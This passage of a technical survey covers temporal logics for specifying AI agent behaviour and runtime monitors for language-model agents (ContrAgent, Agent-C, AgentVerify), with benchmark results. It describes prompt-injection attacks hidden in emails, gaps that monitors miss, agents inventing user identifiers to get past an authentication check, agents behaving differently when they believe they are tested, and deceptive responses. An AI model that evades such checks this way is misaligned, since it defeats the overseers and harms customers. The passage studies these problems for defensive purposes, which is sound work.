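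Their logic HyperLTL gives each run a name. ∀π means "for every run π", ∃π means "for some run π", and each proposition has the name of the run it is about. They used it for security, where a typical requirement is observational determinism: if two runs begin with the same public inputs, their public outputs must always agree, whatever the secret inputs are. The belief about testing can take the place of the secret:

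∀π ∀π′ (action_π ↔ action_π′) W ¬(task_π ↔ task_π′)

Here "action" stands for all the propositions about what the agent does, and "task" for all those about what it has been given to do. The formula means that on any two runs the agent's actions agree at least until the tasks differ. The belief does not appear in the formula, so until then the actions must be the same even if the agent believes on only one of the runs that it is being tested.

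The engineer has to decide what belongs to the task. An agent forms the belief because of something it has observed, perhaps an unusual file name. If the engineer counts the name as part of the task, the tasks differ and the formula allows the agent to behave differently from then on. Otherwise, the agent must ignore the name even when it has good reason to use it.

An agent that picks at random between two equally good routes also violates the formula. Clarkson and colleagues give a more tolerant form, in which for all runs π and π′ there must be a third run with the secret inputs of π and the public inputs and outputs of π′. Applied to the agent, this requires that anything it does under one belief about testing be possible under the other. But this form compares only which behaviours are possible, so an agent that is careless on 1% of its test runs and 60% of its other runs can pass. Excluding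 such an agent requires probabilities, which Clarkson and colleagues left for later work.

If all the quantifiers are of one kind, checking is not much harder than for LTL. The checker runs two copies of the agent side by side, so 1,000 states become up to 1,000,000 pairs. Each change between ∀ and ∃ can make checking exponentially harder. The 2014 prototype checked systems of up to 10 states in about ten seconds or less, but did not scale to 1,000 states. No single run can break the requirement, so a monitor also needs extra memory to keep records of earlier runs and compare new ones with them.

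Statements about knowledge already compare runs, because an agent knows p if p is true on every run that fits what the agent has observed. Clarkson and colleagues reported that HyperLTL can express everything that a common logic of time and knowledge can. Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat showed in *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics* (2014) that, under the standard definitions, each logic can express something the other cannot. Clarkson and colleagues' claim is correct if the quantifiers over runs may also introduce new propositions, as in Wolper's example with t.

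HyperLTL can't express the requirement that there be some later step at which the robot is parked on every possible run, so that a mechanic can arrive at a fixed time. It would have to compare an unlimited number of runs at the same step. The logic of knowledge can express this requirement using an imaginary agent that observes only the passing of time. The requirement is then that, at some later step, this agent knows that the robot is parked. However, the logic of knowledge can't follow several named runs together through time. Bozzelli and colleagues define a logic that includes both. Checking whether a system satisfies a formula of this logic is decidable but non-elementary.

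### Every customer's request

"Every customer's request is answered" looks like an ordinary response requirement, □(request → ◇ answered). But if Anna and Ben each make a request and only Ben gets an answer, this formula can be true, because Ben's answer counts for both. With a fixed list of customers, the engineer can write one formula for each:

□(request_Anna → ◇ answered_Anna) ∧ □(request_Ben → ◇ answered_Ben) ∧ …

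If new customers can keep arriving, no list of per-customer requirements can cover them all. An LTL formula contains finitely many propositions, so there is always a customer it does not mention. The formula therefore has the same truth value in two runs that differ only in whether that customer gets an answer.

First-order temporal logic adds variables for objects, and the requirement becomes

∀x □(request(x) → ◇ answered(x))

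The formula is short, but no algorithm can list all the formulas that are always true in the full logic. Liu and Lakemeyer discuss a similar requirement, that a robot bringing coffee to guests must eventually serve every request. Earlier work on GOLOG, the family of agent languages behind belief programs, expressed this with second-order logic and a fixed-point definition several lines long, which Liu and Lakemeyer call somewhat cumbersome. Checking arbitrary GOLOG programs is undecidable, but Claßen and colleagues found a decidable case in which formulas use only two variables, actions affect only the objects they name, and the program cannot freely choose the objects of its actions.

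Other restrictions limit the quantifiers. *Temporal logic with predicate abstraction* examines a fragment whose formulas can record the place an object occupies now and refer to that place later. The fragment can express that one pebble repeats another's move, but it is less expressive than the full logic.

Engineers often pick one arbitrary customer instead, let the others behave in any way, and show that this customer always gets an answer. The result applies to everyone if the program treats all customers alike, which needs a separate argument. That argument would fail for a program that serves customers in alphabetical order and never reaches Zoe because new customers keep arriving ahead of her.

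### Remembering what it has seen

A robot watches a room with one door. On one of two runs a visitor enters at step 1, and on the other nobody does. At step 2 the door is closed on both runs.

| What the robot sees | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| with a visitor | an open door | someone entering | a closed door |
| without a visitor | an open door | an open door | a closed door |

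If the robot's knowledge depends only on what it sees now, it does not know at step 2 whether anyone is inside, because it would see a closed door in both runs. It does know if it remembers step 1. An agent has perfect recall if it can distinguish two runs whenever its observations have differed at any step so far. In the usual definition, it also knows how many steps have passed.

Perfect recall has a counterpart called no learning: if two runs look the same to the agent now, they will always look the same to it. An agent that unplugs its sensors and follows a stored timetable is an example. For agents with a shared clock, both conditions lead to simple patterns:

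| Condition | Pattern that holds for every p | An agent that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| perfect recall | Know X p → X Know p | a robot whose memory a restart wipes |
| no learning | X Know p → Know X p | a robot that is about to see something unexpected |

LTL formulas cannot define this kind of knowledge, because it depends on other runs. The engineer can't label each state with what the agent knows there either, because the agent can reach the same state with different memories. So the checker has to pair each state with the set of states the agent considers possible. A system with 10 states has up to 1,023 such sets.

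Knowledge about knowledge takes far more computation to check. Suppose a crane may move only if it knows that the rover knows that the area is clear. The checker must track the crane's set of possibilities, each of which pairs a state with a set of states the rover considers possible. Ten states allow up to 5,120 such pairs, and the number of sets of pairs has more than 1,500 digits. A checker rarely reaches all of these sets, but the worst case explains why the older bounds have one exponential for each level of nested knowledge. Cohen and Lomuscio's *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall* studies a logic of knowledge and past time. It reports that for a restricted class of requirements, checking time is polynomial in the size of the system, however deep the nesting.

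In 1989, Halpern and Vardi found that deciding whether a formula about knowledge and time is true in all systems of a given type is usually much harder under the assumption of perfect recall or no learning. For several agents with perfect recall, the problem is non-elementary. It becomes undecidable if formulas may also mention common knowledge, which means that everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on. Checking a formula in one particular system can be easier. For a single agent with perfect recall, checking a formula about knowledge and linear time needs only polynomial space, as in LTL.

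AJPF avoids these difficulties because a BDI agent remembers only what its program stores. The engineer can check □(B visitor → □B visitor), but this formula requires the agent to retain only one belief. Perfect recall would require it to remember everything it has ever observed, including facts nobody thought to specify.

### Harmful and fair

The formula □¬harmful is well-formed LTL, and a model checker can check it once someone has specified the states in which "harmful" is true, but specifying those states is difficult. A robot that blocks a corridor for a minute may annoy one person and keep a doctor from reaching another. Whether this is harm depends on what happens afterwards, what would have happened otherwise, and how much delay people should have to accept. A more expressive logic would help with some of this, for instance by comparing runs, but it would not settle how much delay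 is too much.

"Fair" has the opposite problem, because it has several exact definitions that conflict. Suppose a hospital robot receives a request for clean sheets at step 1 and one for blood at step 2, and can carry only one load at a time. Pnueli's example of fairness, in which whoever asks first is served first, requires the robot to bring the sheets first. A rule that puts urgent requests first requires it to bring the blood first. The fairness condition for schedulers, that no process waits forever, allows either order. An engineer can write each of these rules as a formula and use a model checker to check whether the robot follows it, but the hospital has to decide which rule to adopt.

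Engineers usually replace the disputed word with something measurable, such as "the robot never pushes a person with more than a certain force". A proof then covers the replacement. Alternatively, people or a trained classifier can label states as harmful, and engineers can require the agent never to enter a state with that label. To conclude that the agent never enters a harmful state, they would also need to assume □(labelled harmful ↔ harmful), which is like the assumption about the rescue robot's sensors. Anyone could test the rescue robot's assumption by checking whether there was a human in the square, but two people who look at the blocked corridor can agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether the label is right.

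## Temporal requirements on language-model agents

AJPF can search a BDI agent's program because someone wrote down its plans and beliefs. A language-model agent has no such program. Numerical weights determine what the model writes, and an engineer can't look up a plan or a belief in them. When the model's text contains a tool call, such as a request to refund a customer, the software around the model carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The session ends when the model replies without calling a tool.

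Engineers therefore mostly rely on monitoring, which checks one session at a time. The agent's steps need checking as well as its final answer, because an agent can refund the right sum without checking who asked for it. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) argue in *AgentLTL* that in safety-critical settings, whether an answer is correct depends partly on the procedure used to reach it. They express procedural rules in a language derived from first-order LTL.

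### Tests on tool calls

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents a monitor called ContrAgent. Its requirements are formulas in linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf), since every session ends. Only the agent's actions count as steps. A tool's result is added to the record of the call that produced it, and a user's message updates the context. "Next" therefore means the agent's next action, however long that takes.

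The atomic propositions are tests on calls, results and messages:

| Test | True when |
|---|---|
| Call(refund) | the agent calls the refund tool |
| OutHas(lookup, p) | the result of the lookup tool matches the text pattern p |
| Said(p) | the model's output matches the text pattern p |
| Perm(Q) | the caller holds permission Q |
| Num(refund, amount) ≤ 42 | the amount in the refund call is at most 42 |
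| Cnt(transfer) ≤ 2 | the agent has made at most two transfers so far |

Ordinary software evaluates these tests without calling a language model, so the same session always gets the same verdict. The monitor keeps its counts outside the formula, much as an engineer can add a tick variable to a model of a robot to require a report at every second step.

A requirement in ContrAgent is a contract made of two formulas. The assumption describes the environment, for example that the policy service supplies valid authorizations, and the guarantee describes what the agent must do if the assumption holds. The contract is an implication, so it is vacuously true when the assumption is false. ContrAgent reports this case separately, but not the case where an implication inside the guarantee is vacuously true. For example, if the agent must confirm every refund, a session without refunds gets the same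 final verdict as one in which the agent confirmed them all.

In one example, the guarantee requires that an approval occur, that no refund come before it, and that no refund exceed $42. If the agent has the approval and proposes a refund of $50, ContrAgent rejects the call before any money moves. The guarantee uses the strong "until", which requires the approval to occur, so a session in which the customer only asks about delivery times would fail at the end. Xiao and colleagues use the weak "until" in another example.

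A third example has a more serious mismatch. In English, the rule is that after reading untrusted content, the agent needs a new confirmation before it sends anything. The printed formula, with longer names, is

(¬send U reconfirm) ∨ □¬send

It does not mention reading at all, so the two versions disagree on short sessions:

| The agent's actions | Rule in English | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|
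| reconfirm, read, send | broken | **true** |
| send | met | false |

The formula □(read → (¬send W reconfirm)) expresses the English rule. Xiao and colleagues report that their checker caught a minimal session that breaks the rule and accepted one that obeys it. Such a test can easily miss an error in the formula, because an agent that reads and then sends without any confirmation breaks both the correct formula and the mistaken one.

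### Four verdicts on an unfinished session

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent finite automaton, which reads a session one action at a time and accepts exactly the sessions that satisfy the formula. For example, the requirement that the agent confirm each refund, □(refund → ◇ confirm), has an automaton with two states, "nothing pending" and "confirmation pending". The automaton starts in "nothing pending". A refund moves it to "confirmation pending", a confirmation moves it back, and other actions don't change the state. A session satisfies the formula if the automaton ends in "nothing pending".

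During the session, the monitor also has to consider how the session could continue. There are four possible verdicts:

- Permanently satisfied: every continuation satisfies the formula.
- Permanently violated: every continuation violates it.
- Satisfied so far: the formula would be true if the session ended now, but some continuation violates it.
- Violated so far: the formula would be false if the session ended now, but some continuation satisfies it.

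Here are the verdicts on two formulas as a session proceeds:

| The agent's latest action | ¬refund W approval | □(refund → ◇ confirm) |
|---|---|---|
| looks up the order | satisfied so far | satisfied so far |
| obtains approval | permanently satisfied | satisfied so far |
| issues the refund | permanently satisfied | violated so far |
| sends the confirmation | permanently satisfied | satisfied so far |

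If the agent had tried to issue the refund straight after looking up the order, the call would have permanently violated the first formula. ContrAgent calculates the verdict for a proposed call before the tool runs, so it would have blocked the refund. It would then have removed the call from the record and reported the broken rule to the model.

In practice, ContrAgent rewrites the formula after each action into what remains to be satisfied, rather than building the whole automaton. It reports a permanent violation when the remaining formula simplifies to "false". Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the report can come later than the action that made the violation unavoidable.

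### Why a pending "eventually" cannot justify a block

After the refund, the second formula is violated so far. A monitor that blocked every action leading to this verdict would have to block the refund itself, because the confirmation cannot come first, and the agent could then never issue any refund. Blocking a later action is no better justified, because the agent can still send the confirmation after any action it takes next, so no single action breaks the requirement.

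ContrAgent therefore blocks only on a permanent violation, and this formula never produces one. When the session is about to end, ContrAgent lists the pending obligations and asks the agent to meet them. If the agent does not, the contract fails. By then the customer has the money, so ContrAgent can only record the failure.

An engineer who wants enforcement can replace "eventually" with "next". Under □(refund → X confirm), ContrAgent requires the confirmation immediately after the refund and rejects any other action. This also rules out harmless steps, such as looking up the customer's email address to send the confirmation. The monitor can still only refuse actions, so if the model ends the session instead of confirming, the contract fails in the same way as before.

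### ContrAgent on four benchmarks

Xiao and Liu list Sponsio Labs as an affiliation. ContrAgent's code originally derives from monitoring software that this company publishes, so the company has an interest in the results.

The first benchmark, SOPBench, has customer-service tasks in seven domains. The rules permit some of these tasks and forbid others. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
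|---|---|---|---|
| no rules | 91% | 32% | |
| rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| a second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. This is strong evidence that a fixed check is more reliable than an instruction when the rules are exact. However, SOPBench supplies its rules as a structured graph, which is easier to turn into contracts than a policy in prose. ContrAgent also did worse on recorded sessions from 23 models, catching only about 75% of the unsafe sessions overall and 54.7% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules that their contracts did not cover.

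AgentDojo tests agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads, such as an email. ContrAgent blocked calls with side effects if their target came from a tool result, the user had not named it, and the task did not require it. For agents using GPT-4o, this reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 72.6% to 71.8%. A filter that uses a language model to remove unneeded tools let only 6.84% of attacks succeed, with the same 71.8% of tasks completed, but it added about 500 milliseconds per call, compared with 0.16 milliseconds for ContrAgent. A second version of ContrAgent let through only 0.79% of attacks, but its contracts came from the same attacks it was tested on.

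These results come from replaying old sessions. A replay counts an attack as stopped at the first block, so it can't show whether the agent would have tried another way. The contracts also took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a monitor in real use would not have. Across 22 models, 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call, for instance because the harm was in the agent's written reply.

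R-Judge contains 571 records of agents' behaviour, and the task is to decide which are unsafe. ContrAgent's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o as a judge and about 89% for people. Another system, which uses a language model with a memory of earlier cases, scored higher than ContrAgent.

On τ²-bench, Xiao and colleagues checked recorded customer-service sessions against 37 policy rules. Claude 3.7 reached the right result in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but it did not complete any task four times without breaking a rule. Almost all the violations were of one rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks completed correctly and without violations in all four attempts rises from zero to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.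 Because a contract library is a conjunction of rules, breaking a minor rule fails a session just as breaking a serious one does.

### Checking a call while the model writes it

ContrAgent examines a call after the model has written it. Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, can intervene during the writing. Its language has five main predicates:

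| Predicate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Forall | every call to a tool meets a condition |
| Exists | some call to a tool meets a condition |
| Before | whenever the agent calls one tool, it has called another earlier |
| After | whenever the agent calls one tool, it calls another later |
| Seq | the agent calls one tool and later another |

The predicates can compare data from different calls. In one example, the agent may open an order only if it has already looked up a user by email, the lookup succeeded, and the user it returned owns that order. This prevents the agent from looking up one customer and then opening another customer's order.

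With an open-weight model, where the engineer can control the generation of each piece of text, Agent-C works as follows:

1. The model writes the name of a tool and then its arguments. Agent-C checks that each argument has the right type.
2. Agent-C fetches any facts that the requirement needs from the tools' databases, such as who owns the order.
3. It gives a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, the session so far, the proposed call and the requirement. The solver looks for a continuation of the session that satisfies the requirement.
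4. If there is one, the call goes ahead. If not, Agent-C deletes the call back to the tool's name, and the model writes another.

Step 3 is ContrAgent's criterion in a different form, since Agent-C rejects a call exactly when the call would permanently violate the requirement. As in ContrAgent, a pending After therefore blocks nothing. When the model tries to end the session, the solver checks whether the session may end there. If a required call is still missing, Agent-C marks the session as having ended in error.

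Commercial providers do not expose the probabilities that this method needs, so for their models Agent-C waits for a complete call, checks it, and prompts the model again if the check fails.

In Agent-C, a requirement may refer only to the results of past calls. An engineer can require that the agent receive approval before issuing a refund, because the result is already in the record by then. After cannot require that a later call succeed. For example, it can require the agent to ask the bank for a ruling, but not that the ruling be favourable. Agent-C also does not allow the negation of a Before that mentions results, because the negation requires that the later call happen at some step without the earlier one, and that step may still be in the future.

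Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In the table, "conformance" is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy, and "utility" is the share in which it also completed the task.

| Model and domain | Conformance without Agent-C | With | Utility without Agent-C | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
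| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The 100% figure is almost guaranteed by design, because Agent-C discards every call that breaks the formulas. The utility figures are more informative, since they show that the agents usually found a permitted way to finish. On 17 retail tasks with a hostile user, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the forbidden goal in 29.4% of cases without Agent-C and in none with it. Agent-C also made agents slower. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds instead of 333.

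### Templates for requests and approvals

*AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) offers a library of 23 LTL templates for memory, tool calls, requests to outside services and contact with people. It treats the language model as a component that may choose anything, inside a finite-state model of the surrounding software. A model checker could in principle search all runs of this model, but the evaluation checks recorded sessions one at a time. Therefore, none of these three evaluations could test a branching requirement like AG EF off.

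One template is the response pattern, under which every request to an outside service eventually gets a response. The monitor cannot refute this formula during a session, so it adds a deadline. Each request creates a token with an expiry step, and the monitor reports a violation if the token expires before the response arrives. A late response therefore triggers a violation report even though it satisfies the original formula.

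Another template gives a human a limited time to confirm a critical action:

□(critical_action → ◇[1,k] human_confirm)

In this formula, the confirmation comes within k steps after the action. An agent that deletes a database and gets a confirmation three steps later satisfies the formula if k is at least 3. If the confirmation is meant as permission, the engineer needs the precedence pattern instead, unless critical_action marks only a proposal.

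On 15 invented scenarios, AgentVerify's analysis of complete sessions was right 86.67% of the time, compared with 80% for the best alternative, a lead equivalent to one scenario. The paper is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, so it is better evidence of which requirements people want to express than of how well the method works.

### Machine translation into formulas

People make many mistakes when they write temporal formulas by hand, which is one reason to have a language model translate the policy. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing requirements for such agents, and they consider translation the bottleneck. In one benchmark they report for PDDL, a language that describes planning problems by their objects, starting situation and goal, GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases, but only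 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%.

Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this result as Very Low, the bottom grade on their scale, meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially. GPT-4o is also an old model, and PDDL is not a temporal logic, so the figures can't be assumed to hold for LTL. For LTL, the survey reports that over 90% of translations are grammatically correct, but none of the studies it covers got errors of meaning below 10% for open-ended tasks.

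*AgentVerify* includes a translator that picks a template by keywords. On 23 requirements from the library's own four categories, it identified the right kind of requirement and the right category 87% of the time. All its formulas were valid, and a suitable template was among its first five choices for 78.3% of the requirements. None of these numbers measures whether the final formula means the same as the English sentence.

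Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy for Agent-C. With this translation, an agent using Qwen3-8B got the same scores as with the handwritten version, 100% conformance and 42.11% utility, although the translation contained extra checks. This is encouraging, but it covers only one policy, and a test on complete tasks can miss an error that matters only in situations the tasks never produce.

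ContrAgent's translation relies more on human review. A language model writes a formula with gaps, ordinary software fills the gaps with tests from the fixed list, and a model translates the result back into English for a person to review. The reviewer must notice errors like the one in the reconfirmation rule, where the formula is valid and resembles the original sentence but omits the sentence's condition.

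### When blocking unsafe actions is not enough

Blocking can leave an agent unable to finish its work even when the formulas are correct. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-bench with two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The monitor blocked up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked the direct route, the agents invented user identifiers to get past the authentication check, and they invented more when blocked again.

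This seems to contradict the results for Agent-C, where utility rose on the same benchmark. The size of the model does not explain the difference, since Qwen3-8B completed 42% of retail tasks with Agent-C. Dantas and colleagues point out that Agent-C gets the model to produce a permitted call instead of only refusing the forbidden one. That is a plausible explanation, but nobody has compared the two methods with the same models and rules. The survey rates the certainty of the finding about blocked actions as Very Low because it rests on one study in one domain. It gives the same rating to the claim that monitors achieve 100% conformance.

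The invented identifiers also show how much a requirement's effect depends on the choice of propositions. If the formula requires only that the agent call the authentication tool before opening an order, a call with an invented name satisfies it. Agent-C's version also requires that the lookup succeed and that the user own the order. But it allows any email address, so an agent that guessed the owner's real address would satisfy the formula even if the customer had never given it.

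### What could stand for B

The formula languages of ContrAgent, Agent-C and AgentVerify have no belief operator, but one of Fang's templates implicitly depends on belief. It forbids deceptive responses to a person's query and treats "the response is deceptive" as an atomic proposition. A false response is not deceptive if the agent believes it, so evaluating this proposition requires knowing what the agent believes. With the belief operator made explicit, the requirement for a single claim p is roughly □¬(says p ∧ B ¬p).

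Engineers can often refer to the record instead of using B. To stop unauthorized refunds, they can require that a tool result contain the manager's approval for the order. This is better than □(refund → B approved), which allows a refund by an agent that wrongly believes it has approval. But engineers can't tell from the record whether an agent misread a message or knowingly broke the rule. For that, they need something to stand for B. Candidates include the model's answers when asked, its written reasoning, and what a probe detects in its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

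Suppose an agent refunds order 17 after reading an approval for order 71. The value of B approved at that step could depend on the method:

| What stands for B approved | What the engineer finds | □(refund → B approved) |
|---|---|---|
| the model's answer | asked whether the manager approved the refund, it answers "yes" | **true** |
| its written reasoning | it never mentions approval | false |
| a probe that counts scores above 0.8 as belief | the score is 0.85 | **true** |

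Asking the model is the easiest method, and it can separate ¬B p from B ¬p if the model is allowed to answer "I don't know". But the question becomes part of the text the model reads and may remind the agent to check the approval. The engineer can avoid this by asking a copy of the session instead. The answers may also violate the axioms of belief. For example, a model may answer "yes" to both "Was it approved?" and "Was it refused?", which axiom D rules out. An agent that is trying to deceive also has a reason to lie about what it believes, so this method is weakest for the requirement on deception.

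For Agent-C's tests, Kamath and colleagues added a tool called action_confirmed, which the model calls to state that the user has agreed. The call's only effect is to record the agreement. If the model calls the tool when the user has not agreed, the agreement is still recorded, and any formula that relies on it is satisfied.

A monitor with access to a model's written reasoning can check it for beliefs without asking the model an extra question. ContrAgent's Said(p) could search the text, but a search for "approved" also matches "the manager has not approved this". A second model could interpret the text better, but its verdict would be less predictable. Neither method detects a belief that the model doesn't write down, so □¬B bad would hold for any agent that never writes about bad outcomes, just as it holds for a robot with an unplugged sensor.

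A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from the model's activations whether the model believes p. It does not depend on what the model writes, but it needs access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial providers usually lack. If p is true in every training example where the model believes it, the probe may learn to recognize true statements instead of believed ones. It would then fail when the agent is mistaken, that is, when B p is true but p is false.

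All three methods will sometimes be wrong, and a single error can make an "always" formula fail. Suppose a probe wrongly reports the belief "bad" at 1% of steps, independently each time. In a session of 100 steps by an agent that never has this belief, □¬B bad fails with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The formula □(refund → B approved) is much less sensitive to errors, because the belief matters only at steps with a refund. If a session has one refund and the probe misses a real belief 1% of the time, the formula wrongly fails in only 1% of such sessions.
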